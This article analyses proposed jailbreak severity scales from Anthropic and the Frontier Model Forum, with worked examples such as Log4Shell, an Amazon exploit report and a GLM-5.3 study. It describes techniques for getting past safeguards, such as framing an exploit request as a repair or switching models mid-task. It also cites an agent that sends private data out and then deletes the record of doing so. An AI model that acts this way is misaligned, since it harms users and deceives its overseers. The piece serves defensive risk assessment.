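The biggest difference may be in the first row's highest score. Anthropic's depends on how much the jailbreak helps an expert, while the Forum's depends on how much of the model's own ability the jailbreak unlocks. Fully unlocking a mediocre model therefore seems to fit the Forum's description of a 3, but also its description of a 0 if better tools are freely available. The Forum presumably intends a 0, since it treats a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools as outside the ranking, but the final version should clarify this.

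Adding points can also give a low total to a jailbreak that could do severe harm. On the Forum's 0-to-3 scores, a jailbreak that offers a small gain (1) but is broad, easy and public (3 each) totals 10. Another unlocks everything the model can do (3), but it works for only one kind of attack (1), takes a lot of skilled work (1) and is known only to one research team (0), so it totals 5. The first is more likely to cause some harm soon, but the second could be far worse if a capable intelligence service found it.

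According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum uses capability gain to set both a minimum and a maximum rating. That should keep the first jailbreak from getting the highest rating and the second from getting the lowest. Anthropic relies on its assessors to raise the second jailbreak's band manually.

### Log4Shell, scored twice

Log4Shell was a flaw in free logging software that a huge number of programs used. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw at different dates.

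The severity score of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell depends on when it is used, even if the model does the same thing each time. In December 2021, the jailbreak scores as severe because it gives the attacker something new and valuable, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could find the flaw then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

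The example also shows why it matters that a score can be raised. If the technique found only Log4Shell, its breadth would be 0 even in 2021, and the total could understate what would have been one of the most dangerous findings of the decade. Anthropic's first reason for raising a band covers this case almost exactly.

The rule against lowering a score only stops an assessor from overriding the total on a given day. A later assessment starts again with new points, so the fall to CJS-0 doesn't break the rule.

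### A score for the Amazon report

The scores that follow are the author's own estimate from the public descriptions, not Anthropic's, Amazon's or the Forum's.

The finding scores 0 for **capability gain** because, by Anthropic's account, weaker models could do the same with the report's examples. On Anthropic's scale, this ends the scoring at CJS-0. On the Forum's scale, the provider would handle the finding through its ordinary processes.

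That is a score for the examples, and the technique itself might deserve a higher one. If it had also exposed flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, the capability gain could have been 3 or 4, and the other axes would have counted:

- **Breadth: low to middling.** Asking for a repair instead of a review could work on almost any code, but it helps with only one stage of an attack. It wouldn't get the Forum's top score, which requires two unrelated kinds of attack.
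- **Ease of weaponization: middling.** The request needed no special skill with language models. The researchers did have to turn the output into working scripts by hand.
- **Discoverability: 0, then full points.** The total would have risen when the press described the technique, without any change in the model.

The estimate therefore ranges from CJS-0 to a much higher severity, and nearly all of that range comes from the number for capability gain. A shared scale might have shown both sides in June that this was what they were arguing about, though it wouldn't have settled the argument.

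Kumar and Maple's long Copilot session worked every time, but many of its answers may have been no better than what an attacker could get from a model with weaker safeguards. In that case, the session would score CJS-0. A company repairing Copilot would want to know both how completely the safeguard failed, which the success rate shows, and what an attacker gained from the failure, which these scales measure.

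### Can a moving baseline be fair?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) warned in February, before the Forum wrote a severity scale, that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice.

The baseline moved less than three months after Anthropic published its draft. In September, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI whose weights anyone can download, proved able to build complete exploits on its own. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and report that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They also cite a government assessment by CAISI that found GLM-5.3 unusually capable for a model of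 its type.

A jailbreak that got Fable 5 to write an exploit might therefore have scored high in July and low in October. This is reasonable, because if an attacker can get the same exploit from GLM-5.3 for free, fixing Fable 5 does little to protect anyone, and the provider's staff could spend their time better on other work.

The same reasoning fails when several providers apply it at once. Suppose three companies' models can all find a dangerous type of flaw, and each has an unfixed jailbreak. Each company can score its own jailbreak at 0 by pointing to the other two. Each score is defensible on its own, but an attacker can still use any of the three models. One fix would be to count another company's model in the baseline only for what it does without a jailbreak. Models like GLM-5.3 would still be in the baseline, as they should be, because nobody can recall a model that people have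 already downloaded.

A low score can also hide harm to individual victims. Tom's Hardware gives the example of using a jailbroken model to knock a website offline, which adds little because criminals already sell that service. Spyware for a partner's phone is also easy to buy, so a jailbreak that produces it would probably score 0 on both scales, even though the spyware harms the person whose messages it copies. The Forum stresses that a 0 doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless or that a provider should ignore it. Providers may still ignore these cases, because the scale is meant for setting priorities and they rank last on it.

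### Who should do the scoring?

Resilient Cyber objects that the companies writing Anthropic's scale are the ones whose models it will rate. The article compares this to software vendors running their own vulnerability scoring system, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP to host the scale. OWASP is already developing a broader system, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8. The article discloses that its author is a founding member of that project. It predates the full draft of Anthropic's scale and responds to the outline published on 30 June.

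The objection is fair, but moving the scale to OWASP would only partly address it. The founding members of OWASP's system include people from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and AWS, alongside US government agencies. Whoever owns the rules, outsiders would still struggle to apply them, because they can rarely measure what a jailbreak adds to a hosted model.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the government rate severity. CAISI and the National Security Agency would take in reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and rate it. This would directly answer the question about capability gain. But the government issued the June order and still hasn't published its evaluation, so a public method would matter as much as an official assessor.

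CNAS wrote before Anthropic's draft appeared, and one of its four axes, depth, is missing from both later scales. Depth is whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation or throughout a long task by an agent. Extending a jailbreak from one of these levels to the next can take separate work. According to CNAS, Britain's AI Security Institute built a single-exchange jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours but took days to extend it to agents. The omission is serious for coding agents because a jailbreak that works for only one reply is of little use in an operation that lasts all night.

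### What the scales leave out

Both scales cover only cyber misuse, so a technique that got a code assistant to explain how to culture a pathogen would have to be scored on a different scale. Starting with cybersecurity is reasonable because an assessor can run two models on the same code and compare what they find, while nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a pathogen.

Resilient Cyber also complains that the draft ignores where the model is running. The same technique poses a different risk in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that controls a company's live systems. Similarly, Kumari reports Microsoft's view that severity should depend more on the consequences, such as unauthorised access, than on the technique.

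This criticism is stronger for prompt injection than for strict jailbreaks, because people who jailbreak an agent on their own laptop already control everything it can reach. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale for agents misled by prompt injection. It grades an agent by the worst action it took, from level 0, where it completes only the user's request, to level 6, where the harm escalates over several steps. In its example of level 6, the agent sends private content to an outside address and then deletes the record of sending it.

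A program computes the grade from the log of the agent's actions. In one test, a defence appeared to stop every attack when successful attacks were simply counted, but it had still let the agent act outside the scope of the user's task. A panel of AI models mostly agreed with the program's grades but tended to miss escalating sequences of actions. A company that relied only on a model for grading might therefore underrate the worst cases.

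A company can't decide what to fix first from a severity score alone, even an accurate one. Resilient Cyber reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS and now uses a decision method called SSVC. CVSS doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. Another system, EPSS, uses records of real attacks to estimate the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. The jailbreak scales have no equivalent, and building one would be hard because providers hold most of the records of misuse.

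### Several narrow jailbreaks at once

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a limited jailbreak aimed at a high-risk subject can still be dangerous. Both scales give narrow jailbreaks lower scores, so they can understate this danger, especially when an attacker has several. For example, an attacker might use one technique to get a model to find flaws, a second to get it to write exploits, and a third to get it to hide the result from antivirus software. Different assessors might each give a low rating to one of these narrow techniques, even though together the techniques cover most of an attack.

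Anthropic's third reason for raising a score is meant for this case, but it works only if the assessor knows about the other jailbreaks, which may be in another company's files. In Copilot, a user can switch from a Claude model to a Gemini model partway through a task and use a different jailbreak on each. Anthropic would have one report and Google the other, and neither company would have a reason to raise its score. GitHub might have received both reports or neither.

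A central register of open jailbreaks would let an assessor check for such combinations, and CNAS's proposed intake process could include one. Until something like it exists, a low score for a narrow jailbreak shows only that the company that received the report considered it minor.
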